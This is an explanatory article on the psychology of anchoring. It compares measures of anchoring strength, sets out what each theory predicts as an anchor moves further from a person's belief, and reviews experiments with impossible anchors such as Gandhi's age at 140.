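# How an Anchor's Distance from Belief Changes Its Effect on Numerical and Probability Judgements

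## What anchoring is and how its strength is measured

Anchoring is a bias in numerical judgement. People who consider a number before estimating something usually give an estimate closer to that number than they otherwise would. The number is the anchor, and the quantity or probability they are estimating is the target. Psychologists have found the effect in guesses about river lengths, estate agents' valuations of houses and trial judges' sentencing decisions.

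Published summaries seem to contradict one another about how the effect changes as the anchor moves away from what a person already believed. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack say in *Anchoring effect* that the anchor's extremity makes no difference, citing among other evidence an experiment in which an anchor of 140 years raised estimates of Gandhi's age. According to Plous in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, George Quattrone and colleagues concluded in 1984 that the effect grows with distance until it reaches a ceiling. Chapman and Johnson (2000) describe an experiment in *Incorporating the Irrelevant* in which the most extreme anchors had a smaller proportional effect. These statements can all be true of the same data because they rest on different measures of strength.

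### The two-question procedure

Most experiments follow a procedure that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated various percentages, including the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each one, they watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They then said whether the target percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel (the comparative question) and, after that, estimated the percentage itself (the absolute question). The wheel looked random, but Tversky and Kahneman had rigged it to stop only at 10 or 65, according to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The median estimate of the African share was 25 per cent in the group that saw 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

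Participants in the 1974 study were told to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. That instruction comes close to building an explanation of anchoring into the task. In the version that is now standard, researchers ask only for a best estimate.

Experimenters draw the anchor at random because participants could reasonably take a number chosen by the experimenter as a hint. Mussweiler and colleagues therefore recommend telling participants that something like a wheel of fortune selected the anchors. Participants are not always convinced that the anchors are uninformative. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an experiment with anchors based on social security numbers in which about a third of participants said the anchors were informative. Such suspicions complicate the study of distance in particular, because a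 far-fetched number makes a poor hint.

"Anchoring" can refer to this procedure, its result or the mental process behind the result, and Chapman and Johnson distinguish the three. They define the result as assimilation, the movement of an estimate towards the anchor. Movement away is called contrast, or reversal. The proposed processes include insufficient adjustment (people start at the anchor and stop at the first value that seems plausible) and selective accessibility (comparing the target with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor).

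### Why experiments need a calibration group

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune study, the two groups' estimates differed by 20 points. We don't know how far either anchor moved them, because Tversky and Kahneman reported no group that estimated without a number. If people given no anchor would have said 25 per cent, the anchor of 10 had no effect and the anchor of 65 raised estimates by 20 points. If they would have said 35 per cent, each anchor moved its group by 10 points. A study of experienced trial judges that Mussweiler and colleagues describe has the same limitation. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months, but the comparison doesn't show which demand moved the sentences.

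Measuring an anchor's distance from belief requires the prior belief, the estimate a person would give without seeing the anchor. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman used estimates from a calibration group, which saw no anchors, as a stand-in. Other participants then answered the comparative and absolute questions, with anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's answers. For the length of the Mississippi, the calibration group's median was 800 miles. People who first considered 70 miles gave a median of 300, and people who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. With 800 miles as the prior belief, the anchor distances (the gaps between anchor and belief) are 730 and 1,200 miles.

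Researchers set anchors in different ways. Mussweiler and colleagues describe anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean as typical. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, multiplied and divided the true answer by 1.8. This fixes the anchor's distance from the truth, but people's beliefs can be far from the truth, so this kind of design shows little about the effect of distance from belief.

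Using a calibration group also has a drawback, because its median may not match a particular person's belief. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's design, 15 per cent of the calibration group gave answers above the high anchor, so roughly the same share of the people later given that anchor would have started above it. For them the "high" anchor was low, and assimilation lowered their estimates while raising everyone else's. The comparative question cannot identify these people, because the anchor has already affected the answers to it. Chapman and Johnson (1999) point out in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* that far more than 15 per cent of the anchored participants placed the target beyond the anchor.

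Averaging also blurs the relation between distance and effect. If each person's estimate stops moving once the anchor is more than 30 points from their belief, people with different beliefs will reach that limit at different anchors. The average estimate will therefore level off gradually, even though each person's levels off abruptly.

Classical anchoring tasks do not ask people for an estimate before showing them the anchor. Asking first would be the obvious remedy, but Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that a person's own first answer may act as a second anchor.

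### Four measures of strength

The simplest measure is the shift, which is how far the estimate moves from the prior belief, in the target's units. A shift towards the anchor is positive. The 2,000-mile anchor produced a shift of 700 miles, and the 70-mile anchor a shift of 500.

The proportional pull divides the shift by the anchor distance:

proportional pull = (estimate − belief) / (anchor − belief)

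The anchoring index is 0 when the anchor has no effect, 1 when people adopt the anchor as their answer, and negative when they move away from it. For the Mississippi, it is 700/1,200, or 0.58, for the high anchor and 500/730, or 0.68, for the low one.

Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index compares the two anchored groups with each other:

anchoring index = (median estimate of high group − median estimate of low group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

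The Mississippi figures give an index of 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. When the belief lies between the anchors, the index is an average of the two anchors' proportional pulls, weighted by each anchor's distance from the belief. The formula doesn't include the prior belief, so it also works for studies without a calibration group. The wheel of fortune study has an index of 20/55, or 0.36, and the sentencing study has about the same index.

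The standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d or Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' mean estimates divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. Researchers use it to pool questions about miles with questions about percentages, but it depends on how widely the answers vary as well as how far they move. In one experiment in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), people's estimates of river lengths averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of that difference across people gave a standardised effect of 1.18. If the difference had varied half as much from person to person, the same 1,567 kilometres would have given an effect of 2.36.

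The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. The Many Labs project, a large replication effort, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with about 5,000 people. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reports that on every question the raw difference between the groups was smaller than in 1995, yet the project reported a larger effect size. The post offers two possible reasons, a narrower spread of answers in the replication and a different method of calculation, but could not establish which was right.

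Jacowitz and Kahneman also pooled their questions by converting each anchored estimate into its percentile among the calibration group's answers. Percentiles stop at 100, so once an estimate exceeds nearly all the calibration answers, a further rise hardly changes its percentile. An effect that is still growing in the original units, such as miles, can therefore appear to have levelled off.

These measures describe groups much better than individuals. Röseler and colleagues tested four ways of scoring one person's susceptibility across 41 studies. One of them, the 0–1 score, equals one minus the proportional pull, with the true answer used in place of the person's belief. A person's scores on one question correlated at only about 0.13, on average, with their scores on another. In Weber and Röseler's experiment, most questions showed a clear anchoring effect between groups, but three of the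 four scoring methods had effectively zero reliability for individuals, and the fourth had a reliability of 0.15. A curve of effect against distance drawn from a handful of one person's answers would be mostly noise.

### One set of results under different measures

In a hypothetical experiment, a group of people believe an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Researchers split the group at random and give each part a different anchor.

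| Anchor (%) | Anchor distance (points) | Estimate (%) | Shift (points) | Proportional pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 24 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 70 | 28 | 8 | 0.11 |

The effect doubles and then levels off when measured by the shift, but falls throughout when measured by the proportional pull. A standardised effect size would follow the shift as long as the spread of estimates stayed the same, so it would be equal for the anchors 60 and 90. The anchoring index is misleading here because every anchor lies on the same side of the belief. It is zero for the pair 60 and 90, although each of those anchors moved estimates by 8 points.

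The conflicting summaries all fit this table. Comparing 60 with 90 suggests that extremity makes no difference, following the shift from the first row suggests that the effect grows up to a ceiling, and dividing the shift by distance suggests that far anchors are weaker.

### Four possible shapes

The dispute becomes easier to state as a question about a curve, with anchor distance along the bottom and shift up the side. There are four main candidates:

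- A straight line, where each extra point of distance adds the same amount of shift and the proportional pull stays constant.
- Diminishing growth, where the shift keeps rising but each extra point of distance adds less.
- A plateau, where the shift rises up to some distance and a more distant anchor then produces no further shift.
- A rise followed by a fall, where the shift peaks and then shrinks, perhaps to nothing and perhaps past zero into contrast.

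The proportional pull eventually declines under every shape but the straight line, so finding a decline rules out only the straight line. The shape also matters in practice. Plous infers from Quattrone's conclusion that negotiators and advertisers will generally do best by staking out extreme opening positions. That would be good advice if the effect followed a straight line, but Quattrone's conclusion describes a plateau, where an extreme demand gains nothing over a merely high one. If the curve turns down, the extreme demand does worse.

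An experiment with one high and one low anchor cannot distinguish these four shapes. The high anchor supplies one point on the curve, and the only other fixed point is the origin, where the anchor equals the belief and so cannot shift it. All four shapes can pass through both points. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's Mississippi study, the high anchor lay 1,200 miles above the belief and shifted estimates by 700. An anchor of 3,200 miles would have doubled the distance. The median estimate for that anchor would be 2,200 miles if the effect grew in a straight line, 1,500 if it had already levelled off at the 2,000-mile anchor, somewhere in between if its growth was diminishing, and less than 1,500 if it had passed its peak.

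Comparing the low and high anchors does not isolate the effect of distance. The pull was 0.68 for the low anchor, which is 730 miles from the belief, and 0.58 for the high anchor, which is 1,200 miles from it. But the anchors lie on opposite sides of the belief, and the sides may differ for reasons unrelated to distance, if only because no river is shorter than zero miles. Which anchor is further away also depends on the scale. In miles, 2,000 is further from 800 than 70 is, but in ratios 70 is further, since 800 is more than eleven times 70 and 2,000 is only two and a half times 800. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, the low anchor's pull drops to 0.40 and the high anchor's rises to 0.69.

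Several anchors on the same side of the belief are more informative, though three may still be too few. In the invented example, the shifts of 8 points at both 60 and 90 could reflect a plateau or a curve that peaked at 75 and was falling by 90.

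## What each theory predicts as the anchor moves away

Most theories of anchoring were first proposed to explain why anchors work at all. Some also include a prediction about how the effect changes as the anchor moves further from belief. For the rest, that prediction has to be worked out from the proposed mechanism.

### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman proposed this theory, and later psychologists suggested a reason why people would stop short. A person first decides whether the anchor is too high or too low. They then move away from it in the right direction, checking at each step whether the new value is plausible, and stop at the first one that is. That value is the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor. In this theory, the plausible range is all the values the person would accept for this target.

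Imhoff and Barker (2023), in *Connecting the dots*, give the example of a police officer who must estimate the size of a protest after hearing the size of a counter-protest. Suppose the officer finds anything from 2,000 to 5,000 people plausible. The officer would adjust down from a counter-protest of 150,000 and stop at 5,000, or adjust up from one of 20 and stop at 2,000. A counter-protest of 1.5 million would also lead to an answer of 5,000, so the curve has reached a plateau. If the officer's prior belief was 3,500, both large anchors produce a shift of 1,500, but the proportional pull falls from about 0.01 to 0.001.

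The theory is harder to apply to anchors inside the plausible range. Taken literally, it predicts that an officer given an anchor of 4,000 will answer 4,000, a proportional pull of 1, because the anchor passes the first check. Mussweiler and colleagues conclude instead that a plausible anchor gives people no reason to adjust, so the theory doesn't explain its effect. As evidence that plausible anchors do have effects, Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced valuations of a house listed at $74,900. Mussweiler and colleagues therefore restrict insufficient adjustment to anchors that people know to be wrong, especially ones they think of themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and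 adjust downwards because they know that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature.

The plateau also depends on people finishing the adjustment. If they give up after moving a fixed distance, their estimate keeps rising with the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler and colleagues formalized the theory, predicting that people with less time to adjust end up closer to the anchor. Their four studies, with 898 participants in total, did not confirm this prediction.

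### Selective accessibility

According to selective accessibility, anchoring starts with how people answer the comparative question. Strack and Mussweiler suppose that people asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles test the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long. They look for facts that fit, and may picture the river running all the way from the north of the United States to the south. For an anchor of 200 miles, thinking about Louisiana would be enough. What they called to mind is still easily accessible when they reach the absolute question, and they base their estimate on it.

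Mussweiler and Strack tested the middle of this chain in an experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe. Participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. They recognised words associated with expensive cars, such as Mercedes and BMW, faster after the high anchor, and words associated with cheap cars, such as VW, faster after the low one.

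As long as people take the anchor seriously, a more distant one should bring more extreme facts to mind and shift the estimate further. But anyone who knows that no river is 25,000 miles long can answer the comparative question without thinking about the Mississippi in particular, so few facts about it come to mind to influence the later estimate. On selective accessibility alone, an impossible anchor should therefore have a weaker effect than one that is merely high, and the curve should rise and then fall. For impossible anchors, however, Strack and Mussweiler added a step in which people first adjust to the edge of the plausible range and may then test that edge value in the usual way.

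Under selective accessibility, the fall should begin further out than the plateau predicted by insufficient adjustment. A person might think that the Mississippi is between 500 and 1,500 miles long, while accepting that some rivers reach 5,000. An anchor of 3,000 miles is then implausible for the Mississippi but possible for a river. Under insufficient adjustment, the shift would stop growing once the anchor reached 1,500 miles. Under selective accessibility, it could still be growing at 3,000, because general knowledge about rivers doesn't settle whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than that. An experimenter who calls an anchor "implausible" may mean implausible for the Mississippi or implausible for any river.

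Strack and Mussweiler also proposed that people may move away from the anchor, an effect called contrast, if they regard the facts they have recalled as unrepresentative of the target and use them as a standard of comparison. To test this, they had some students compare one thing with an anchor and then estimate another, such as the winter temperature in Antarctica followed by the temperature in Hawaii. High anchors led to estimates 0.34 standard deviations below the average, and low anchors to estimates 0.34 above it. The experiment had only 32 participants, and it changed the target but not the anchors. It is therefore some evidence that the mechanism can produce contrast, but not that distance alone would.

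### Conversational inference and persuasion

In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker is trying to be informative. A participant who applies this assumption to an experiment may reason that nobody would ask about 2,000 miles unless the answer was near it, and so give an estimate close to that figure. Mussweiler and colleagues think such inferences may well explain the influence of obviously relevant numbers, such as the listing price of a house.

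Under this theory, a number that cannot be a hint, because it is impossible or obviously random, should have no effect. The shift should therefore grow with distance while the anchor is credible and fall to zero once it is not. However, people may still infer a direction from an absurd number. Someone asked whether a tower is taller than five kilometres, for example, might infer that it is unusually tall.

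Conversational inference does not specify how the curve falls from its peak to zero. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates one way this could happen, but it is not a model from the anchoring literature.

Suppose someone is estimating a percentage, and their belief follows a normal distribution centred on 50 with standard deviation *s*. They think the anchor is equally likely to be an informative number, which equals the true answer plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation *t*, or a random number spread evenly over 0 to 100.

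If they knew that the anchor was random, they would ignore it. If they knew that it was informative, they would combine it with their belief and move a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of the way towards it. The vaguer their belief and the more accurate the anchor, the larger this fraction is. Since they don't know which kind of anchor they have, they scale the movement down by the probability that it is informative:

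shift = P(informative given the anchor) × s²/(s² + t²) × anchor distance

This probability drops as the anchor moves away, because an informative number would seldom land far from the belief. The probability density of an informative anchor at distance *d* is

f(d) = exp(−d² / (2(s² + t²))) / √(2π(s² + t²))

while a random anchor has a density of 0.01 everywhere. Since the two kinds were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the anchor is informative is f(d) / (f(d) + 0.01). With *s* and *t* both equal to 10, the results are as follows.

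| Anchor distance (points) | Probability that the anchor is informative | Shift (points) | Proportional pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The shift peaks at a distance of about 20 points and then shrinks towards zero without becoming negative, so this reasoner shows no contrast. Their answers are correct, given what they believe about where anchors come from.

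The curve depends heavily on how confident the person is at the start that the anchor is informative. If they are 90 per cent sure, the peak moves out to an anchor distance of about 29 points, and the largest shift rises to about 11 points. If they are certain, the curve becomes a straight line with a proportional pull of 0.5 and no peak. Someone certain that the anchor is random doesn't change their estimate. Two experiments with identical anchors could therefore produce different curves if one convinced more of its participants that the numbers came from a wheel.

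The persuasion account also predicts that an anchor's influence peaks at a moderate distance. It treats the anchor like a position someone is arguing for. A position close to what the listener already thinks cannot move them far. A more distant one leaves room for a larger change, but the listener also finds more to object to, and beyond some point the objections reduce its influence.

### Numeric priming

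According to numeric priming, the simplest of the theories, considering a number makes it more accessible in memory, and it then influences the next numerical judgement, whatever that judgement is about. If so, anchoring should occur even without a comparative question, and Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) reported five studies in which it did in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*. Mussweiler and colleagues describe one in which some participants copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579 and others copied out words. All of them then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would develop cancer in the next 40 years. Those who had copied the numbers gave higher estimates. According to Wilson and colleagues, the effect occurs only if people pay enough attention to the number.

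If the number itself is all that matters, there is no reason for its influence to stop at the edge of the plausible range. Two impossible anchors should lead to two different estimates. The simplest version treats the estimate as a weighted average of belief and anchor:

estimate = (1 − w) × belief + w × anchor

If the anchor's weight *w* is constant, the proportional pull is *w* at every distance and the curve is a straight line. With a belief of 800 miles and a weight of a tenth, an anchor of 25,000 miles would produce an estimate of 3,220 miles for the Mississippi, and an anchor of 50,000 miles would produce 5,720, which is longer than any real river. A defender of numeric priming could reply that the weight shrinks for distant anchors, since the theory doesn't specify its value. The curve would then bend, but different impossible anchors would still generally give different estimates.

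Evidence suggests that anchoring depends on more than the number itself. Strack and Mussweiler had 32 students compare a dimension of a landmark with a high or low anchor, for example by saying whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. Some then estimated the same dimension and some a different one, such as the gate's width. Estimates after high anchors were 1.75 standard deviations above those after low anchors when the dimension stayed the same, but 0.24 above when it changed. The numbers were the same in both conditions, so priming by the number alone should have produced equal gaps. Mussweiler and colleagues add that anchoring effects can last for a week, although people come across many other numbers in that time.

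Wong and Kwong suggested a variant in which people retain only the anchor's absolute value, so −50°C acts as 50, which also changes its distance from what they believe. If someone believes the answer is −20°C, the anchor would then pull their estimate upwards. An experimenter measuring from −50 would record contrast, because the estimate moved away from −50.

### Scale distortion

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing their idea of the target. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2019), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, illustrate the theory with the weight of a giraffe. Someone might normally consider 1,000 pounds a reasonable estimate, but after they have thought about 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds feels enormous. The giraffe seems no lighter than before, but they give a smaller number because it now seems to fit.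 A contrast effect on the scale thus produces assimilation, moving the estimate toward the anchor.

Imhoff and Barker state that this theory predicts "a purely linear effect", in which the effects of successive anchors add up. They cite a later paper by Mochon and Frederick for the additivity. But additivity doesn't determine how a single anchor's effect grows with distance, because the effects of several anchors could add up even if each one levels off.

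Scale distortion predicts a straight line only if the distortion also grows in proportion to the anchor's distance. That is possible, but contrast doesn't always behave this way. Imhoff and Barker mention research on facial attractiveness in which more extreme comparison faces produced a weaker contrast effect. If contrast between numbers followed the same pattern, scale distortion would predict a curve.

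The line might also be straight on one scale and curved on another. Suppose the ratio of the anchor to the belief distorts the scale, and each fourfold increase in that ratio doubles the estimate. For a belief of 800 miles, an anchor of 3,200 would lead to an estimate of 1,600, and an anchor of 12,800 would lead to 3,200. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. In miles, the proportional pull falls from 0.33 to 0.20, so the shift grows at a diminishing rate. Scale distortion therefore predicts that the shift will keep growing only as long as the underlying contrast does, and a straight line is one special case.

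### Extremeness aversion

Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons propose that an anchor makes values far from it feel extreme, and that people who are unsure of an answer prefer not to give one that feels extreme. They tested this in seven studies with 5,279 participants by changing how extreme an adjustment felt while keeping the anchor the same.

In the first six studies, participants could move only a limited distance from the anchor. The limit depended on the last digit of their phone number, so they could see that it was arbitrary. In the fifth study, participants saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game before making their own, which could differ from the expert's by at most 6 to 15 points, depending on the digit. Of those with a limit of 6, 44 per cent moved the full 6 points, while 57 per cent of those with a limit of 15 moved at least that far. The bonus payments should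 have had the opposite effect, because a person with a limit of 6 could win by choosing the limit whenever the true total lay at or beyond it.

Participants might have treated the ends of the permitted range as extra anchors, so in the sixth study Lewis and colleagues showed everyone the same row of numbers and varied only which ones could be selected. The result was stronger. The share of participants who moved at least 5 points was 19 per cent with a limit of 5 and 39 per cent with a limit of 14. The seventh study had no limits. Participants first said whether the number of hits in a baseball game would fall within a certain distance of an expert's prediction, and then made their own prediction. They moved an average of 2.82 hits from the expert's figure when that distance was 1 hit, and 4.03 when it was 9.

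Insufficient adjustment does not easily explain these results, because a limit on the answer does not change which value is the first plausible one. The results also don't show how an anchor's effect changes with distance, because Lewis and colleagues measured movement away from the anchor, had no calibration group in these comparisons, and did not vary the distance between anchor and belief. They predict that an anchor has most influence when it makes the values people would otherwise have given feel more extreme. A distant anchor should do that more than a near one, so the shift should grow with distance, but they don't predict by how much.

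If people avoid adjusting far from an anchor, their estimates could shift in proportion to the anchor's distance from their belief or by an amount that levels off, depending on how strongly they dislike each extra unit of adjustment. Suppose, for illustration, that they choose the estimate with the lowest total penalty, which is the squared distance from their belief plus a penalty for distance from the anchor. If the anchor penalty is a quarter of the squared distance, the best shift is always a fifth of the anchor's distance from the belief, so anchors 20, 40 and 80 points away produce shifts of 4, 8 and 16 points. If the anchor penalty is instead 10 times the unsquared distance, the best shift is 5 points for all three anchors.

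### The noise account

Lee and Morewedge (2022), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, argue that the size of an anchoring effect depends jointly on bias towards the anchor, which may come from any of the processes above, and noise, the random variation in people's judgements. Judgements of larger quantities are noisier. For example, guesses about the number of dots in a field vary more when there are 500 dots than when there are 50. Noise widens the range of values that seem plausible, so the bias can shift judgements further.

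In 11 experiments, 3,552 adults stated prices for things such as hotels and doughnuts or estimated the number of dots in a display. Anchoring effects increased with the magnitude of the quantity being judged. Comparisons between relevant and irrelevant anchors indicated that noise amplified an existing bias but did not create anchoring effects by itself.

The noise account predicts that the other theories' curves will stretch when people are less sure of their beliefs, but it has no curve of its own. Under insufficient adjustment, a wider plausible range makes the plateau begin further out and at a larger shift. Similarly, for the uncertain reasoner in the earlier illustration, doubling the standard deviation of their belief from 10 to 20 moves the peak from about 20 points to about 30 and raises the largest shift from 5.1 points to about 10. An anchor $50 above a person's belief could therefore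 lie far beyond the point where the curve flattens or peaks for a doughnut, but well short of it for a hotel room. Plotting both sets of results against distance in dollars would mix different parts of the curve. Measuring distance in standard deviations of the calibration group's estimates reduces this problem if disagreement between people is a fair guide to how unsure each of them is.

### The predictions side by side

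Comparing two impossible anchors on the same side of the belief helps distinguish the theories. Insufficient adjustment predicts the same estimate for both, numeric priming predicts different estimates, and conversational inference predicts that neither anchor will have any effect. Adding a high but plausible anchor also tests selective accessibility, which by itself predicts a larger shift for that anchor than for the impossible ones.

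We can't always infer the cause of a curve from its shape, because several theories can predict a plateau and several can predict a peak. The mechanisms may also operate together. Lewis and colleagues allow that scale distortion and effortful adjustment could act alongside extremeness aversion. If half of a group adjusted to the edge of the plausible range while the other half ignored impossible anchors, the average shift would fall as the anchor became impossible and then level off above zero, a shape that neither process produces alone.

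| Theory | Predicted curve of shift against anchor distance | Prediction for impossible anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Plateau outside the plausible range; unclear inside it | All those on one side give the same estimate |
| Selective accessibility alone | Rise, then fall | Weaker effect than a high but plausible anchor |
| Conversational inference | Rise while the anchor is credible, then fall to zero | No effect |
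| Reasoner unsure whether the anchor is informative (illustration) | Smooth rise and fall towards zero | Almost no effect |
| Persuasion account | Peak at a moderate distance | Weaker effect than a moderate anchor |
| Numeric priming | Straight line if the anchor's weight is fixed | Different anchors give different estimates |
| Scale distortion | Straight line according to Imhoff and Barker; other shapes if the contrast is not proportional to distance | Larger shift for more extreme anchors, if the contrast keeps growing |
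| Extremeness aversion | Growth with distance; a straight line or a plateau, depending on the dislike of extremeness | No specific prediction |
| Noise account | Stretches the curve of whichever bias is at work | Depends on that bias |

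## Experiments with impossible anchors

An impossible anchor is a number nobody would accept for the kind of quantity being judged, such as 140 years for a man's age at death. Experimenters use such anchors to test how an anchor affects judgements when it is very far from what people believe.

### Early evidence for a plateau

In 1984 George Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the Beatles had more or fewer than 100,025 top-ten records. People then gave their own estimates. Plous reports in *Anchoring and Adjustment* that these absurd anchors affected estimates as much as more plausible high ones did. Quattrone's team concluded that an anchor's effect grows with its distance from the estimate people would have given without it,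 then levels off.

"Worked just as well" must refer to the size of the shift in estimates, since the shift as a proportion of the anchor's distance from belief would have been far smaller for the absurd anchors. The conclusion that an anchor's effect grows with distance up to a ceiling also needs evidence for both the growth and the ceiling. Equal estimates after a high anchor and an absurd one support the ceiling, but evidence of growth would require weaker effects from anchors closer to the belief. Quattrone's team never published the manuscript, and Plous gives the conclusion without means or sample sizes, so it is hard to say how firmly the data supported either part.

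The team attributed the ceiling to insufficient adjustment. Chapman and Johnson describe a 1981 version of the work in which the team found larger anchoring effects on questions where people judged the plausible range to be broad, as that theory predicts. But people who know little about a target might also rely more on any number they hear, so the result doesn't establish that adjustment is the cause.

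### Prices for lotteries

The prizes given in a lottery question show which selling prices are impossible, since no one should demand more than the top prize or accept less than the smallest. In *The limits of anchoring*, Chapman and Johnson (1994) had people consider an amount of money, the anchor, and then state the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery. Anchors above the top prize or below the smallest still influenced the selling prices.

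In a second experiment, the anchors went up to 28 times the lottery's expected value (the average amount it would pay over many plays). The most extreme anchors had a proportionally smaller effect than anchors close to the expected value. This rules out a straight line, and therefore the version of numeric priming that gives the anchor a fixed weight, but the other three shapes remain possible.

Chapman and Johnson proposed that people search for information that confirms the anchor. Someone considering a low price for a lottery may think of the chance of winning nothing, while someone considering a high price may think of the top prize. Little about the lottery supports a price many times its value, so this search should yield less as the anchor becomes more extreme. Conversational inference explains these experiments less well, because participants were stating their own prices and the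 experimenter had no correct answer to hint at. Some people may still have treated the anchor as a clue to what others would ask.

### Gandhi at 9 and at 140

The best-known impossible anchors come from the third experiment in Strack and Mussweiler's 1997 paper. Sixty-seven students answered pairs of comparative and absolute questions on a computer, and eight of these pairs counted towards the results. Each of the eight had four possible anchors. Two were plausible, about one standard deviation above and below the mean of a calibration group of 151 people. The other two were more than ten standard deviations from the mean, except where a number that extreme would have made no sense. Forty other students rated how plausible the anchors were, and Strack and Mussweiler kept only those that more than 80 per cent of the raters placed in one of the extreme categories.

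Strack and Mussweiler converted each answer into standard deviations from the average answer to the same question so that they could combine the questions. Estimates after high plausible anchors were 0.17 standard deviations above those after low plausible anchors. The gap was 0.42 for impossible anchors. They had predicted a larger effect for impossible anchors, but the difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance. They concluded that impossible anchors were at least as effective as plausible ones.

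By the proportional measure, the impossible anchors had a much weaker effect. Most were at least ten times as far from the calibration mean as the plausible anchors, but the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was only two and a half times as large. An effect proportional to distance would have produced a gap of about 1.7.

The results for individual questions are less clear than the average. For all eight questions, the table shows the change in estimate per unit of anchor between the plausible and impossible high anchors. This is the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. It is constant where estimates follow a straight line, zero where they level off, and negative where a more distant anchor leads to a smaller shift.

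| Question | Plausible high anchor | Mean estimate | Impossible high anchor | Mean estimate | Change per unit of anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter temperature (°C) | −17 | −17.1 | 45 | −37.2 | −0.32 |
| Gandhi's age (years) | 79 | 67.9 | 140 | 66.7 | −0.02 |
| Altitude of Ulm (m) | 320 | 276 | 10,500 | 558 | 0.03 |
| Aristotle's year of birth | 220 BC | 298 BC | AD 1832 | 140 BC | 0.08 |
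| Length of a whale (m) | 49 | 60 | 900 | 142 | 0.10 |
| Length of the Elbe (km) | 890 | 676 | 45,000 | 10,125 | 0.21 |
| Leonardo da Vinci's year of birth | 1698 | 1544 | 1952 | 1633 | 0.35 |
| Einstein's first visit to the United States | 1939 | 1807 | 1992 | 1928 | 2.28 |

For comparison, both anchors in Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment were possible, and estimates rose with each metre added to the anchor by 0.42 metres for the Brandenburg Gate and 0.71 metres for Cologne Cathedral. Most of the figures in the table are well below these, which fits a curve that flattens. But they don't all fit a plateau, because the impossible anchor led to a higher mean than the plausible one on six of the eight questions and a lower mean on the other two.

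Each of these means comes from only about 17 people, so a few extreme answers can change it a lot, and medians would have been more reliable. The mean estimate of the Elbe's length after the 45,000-kilometre anchor is longer than any river on Earth. Four answers of around 41,000 kilometres would produce this mean if the other thirteen people answered like the group that saw 890. On the Einstein question, the mean answer after an anchor of 1939 is decades before Einstein was born.

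The results for low anchors are no more consistent. People who compared Ulm's altitude with 1,700 metres below sea level gave a mean estimate of 490 metres, against 233 metres for people who compared it with a plausible 150 metres. The impossible low anchor also led to a higher estimate than the plausible one on the Leonardo and Einstein questions.

The question of Gandhi's age at death has become the standard example of an absurd anchor. Students who considered 140 years gave a mean estimate of 66.7, and students who considered 9 gave 50.1. The low anchor accounts for this whole difference. The plausible anchors of 64 and 79 lay about one standard deviation on either side of the calibration mean, which puts that mean at around 71 or 72. Compared with this baseline, the anchor of 9 lowered estimates by about 21 years, and the anchor of 140 also lowered them, by about 5.

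Strack and Mussweiler used the impossible anchors to argue that anchoring doesn't depend on conversational inference, since people wouldn't take 45,000 kilometres as a hint about the length of the Elbe. The differences between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates support this argument, unless people took the absurd numbers as a hint to guess high or low.

### Quick comparisons and slow estimates

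Strack and Mussweiler also recorded how long people took to answer. If general knowledge is enough to reject an impossible anchor, the comparison should be quick. A plausible anchor should take longer to compare, but the thinking it requires should help people answer the absolute question faster.

Strack and Mussweiler found that people answered the comparative question faster with an impossible anchor than with a plausible one, but then took longer to answer the absolute question. Converted back from the logarithms in the paper, typical times for the comparative question were about 6.5 seconds with an impossible anchor and 7.2 seconds with a plausible one. For the absolute question, they were about 6.6 and 4.4 seconds respectively. With plausible anchors, people who spent longer on the comparative question tended to answer the absolute question faster (a correlation of −0.21), but with impossible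 anchors the two times were unrelated.

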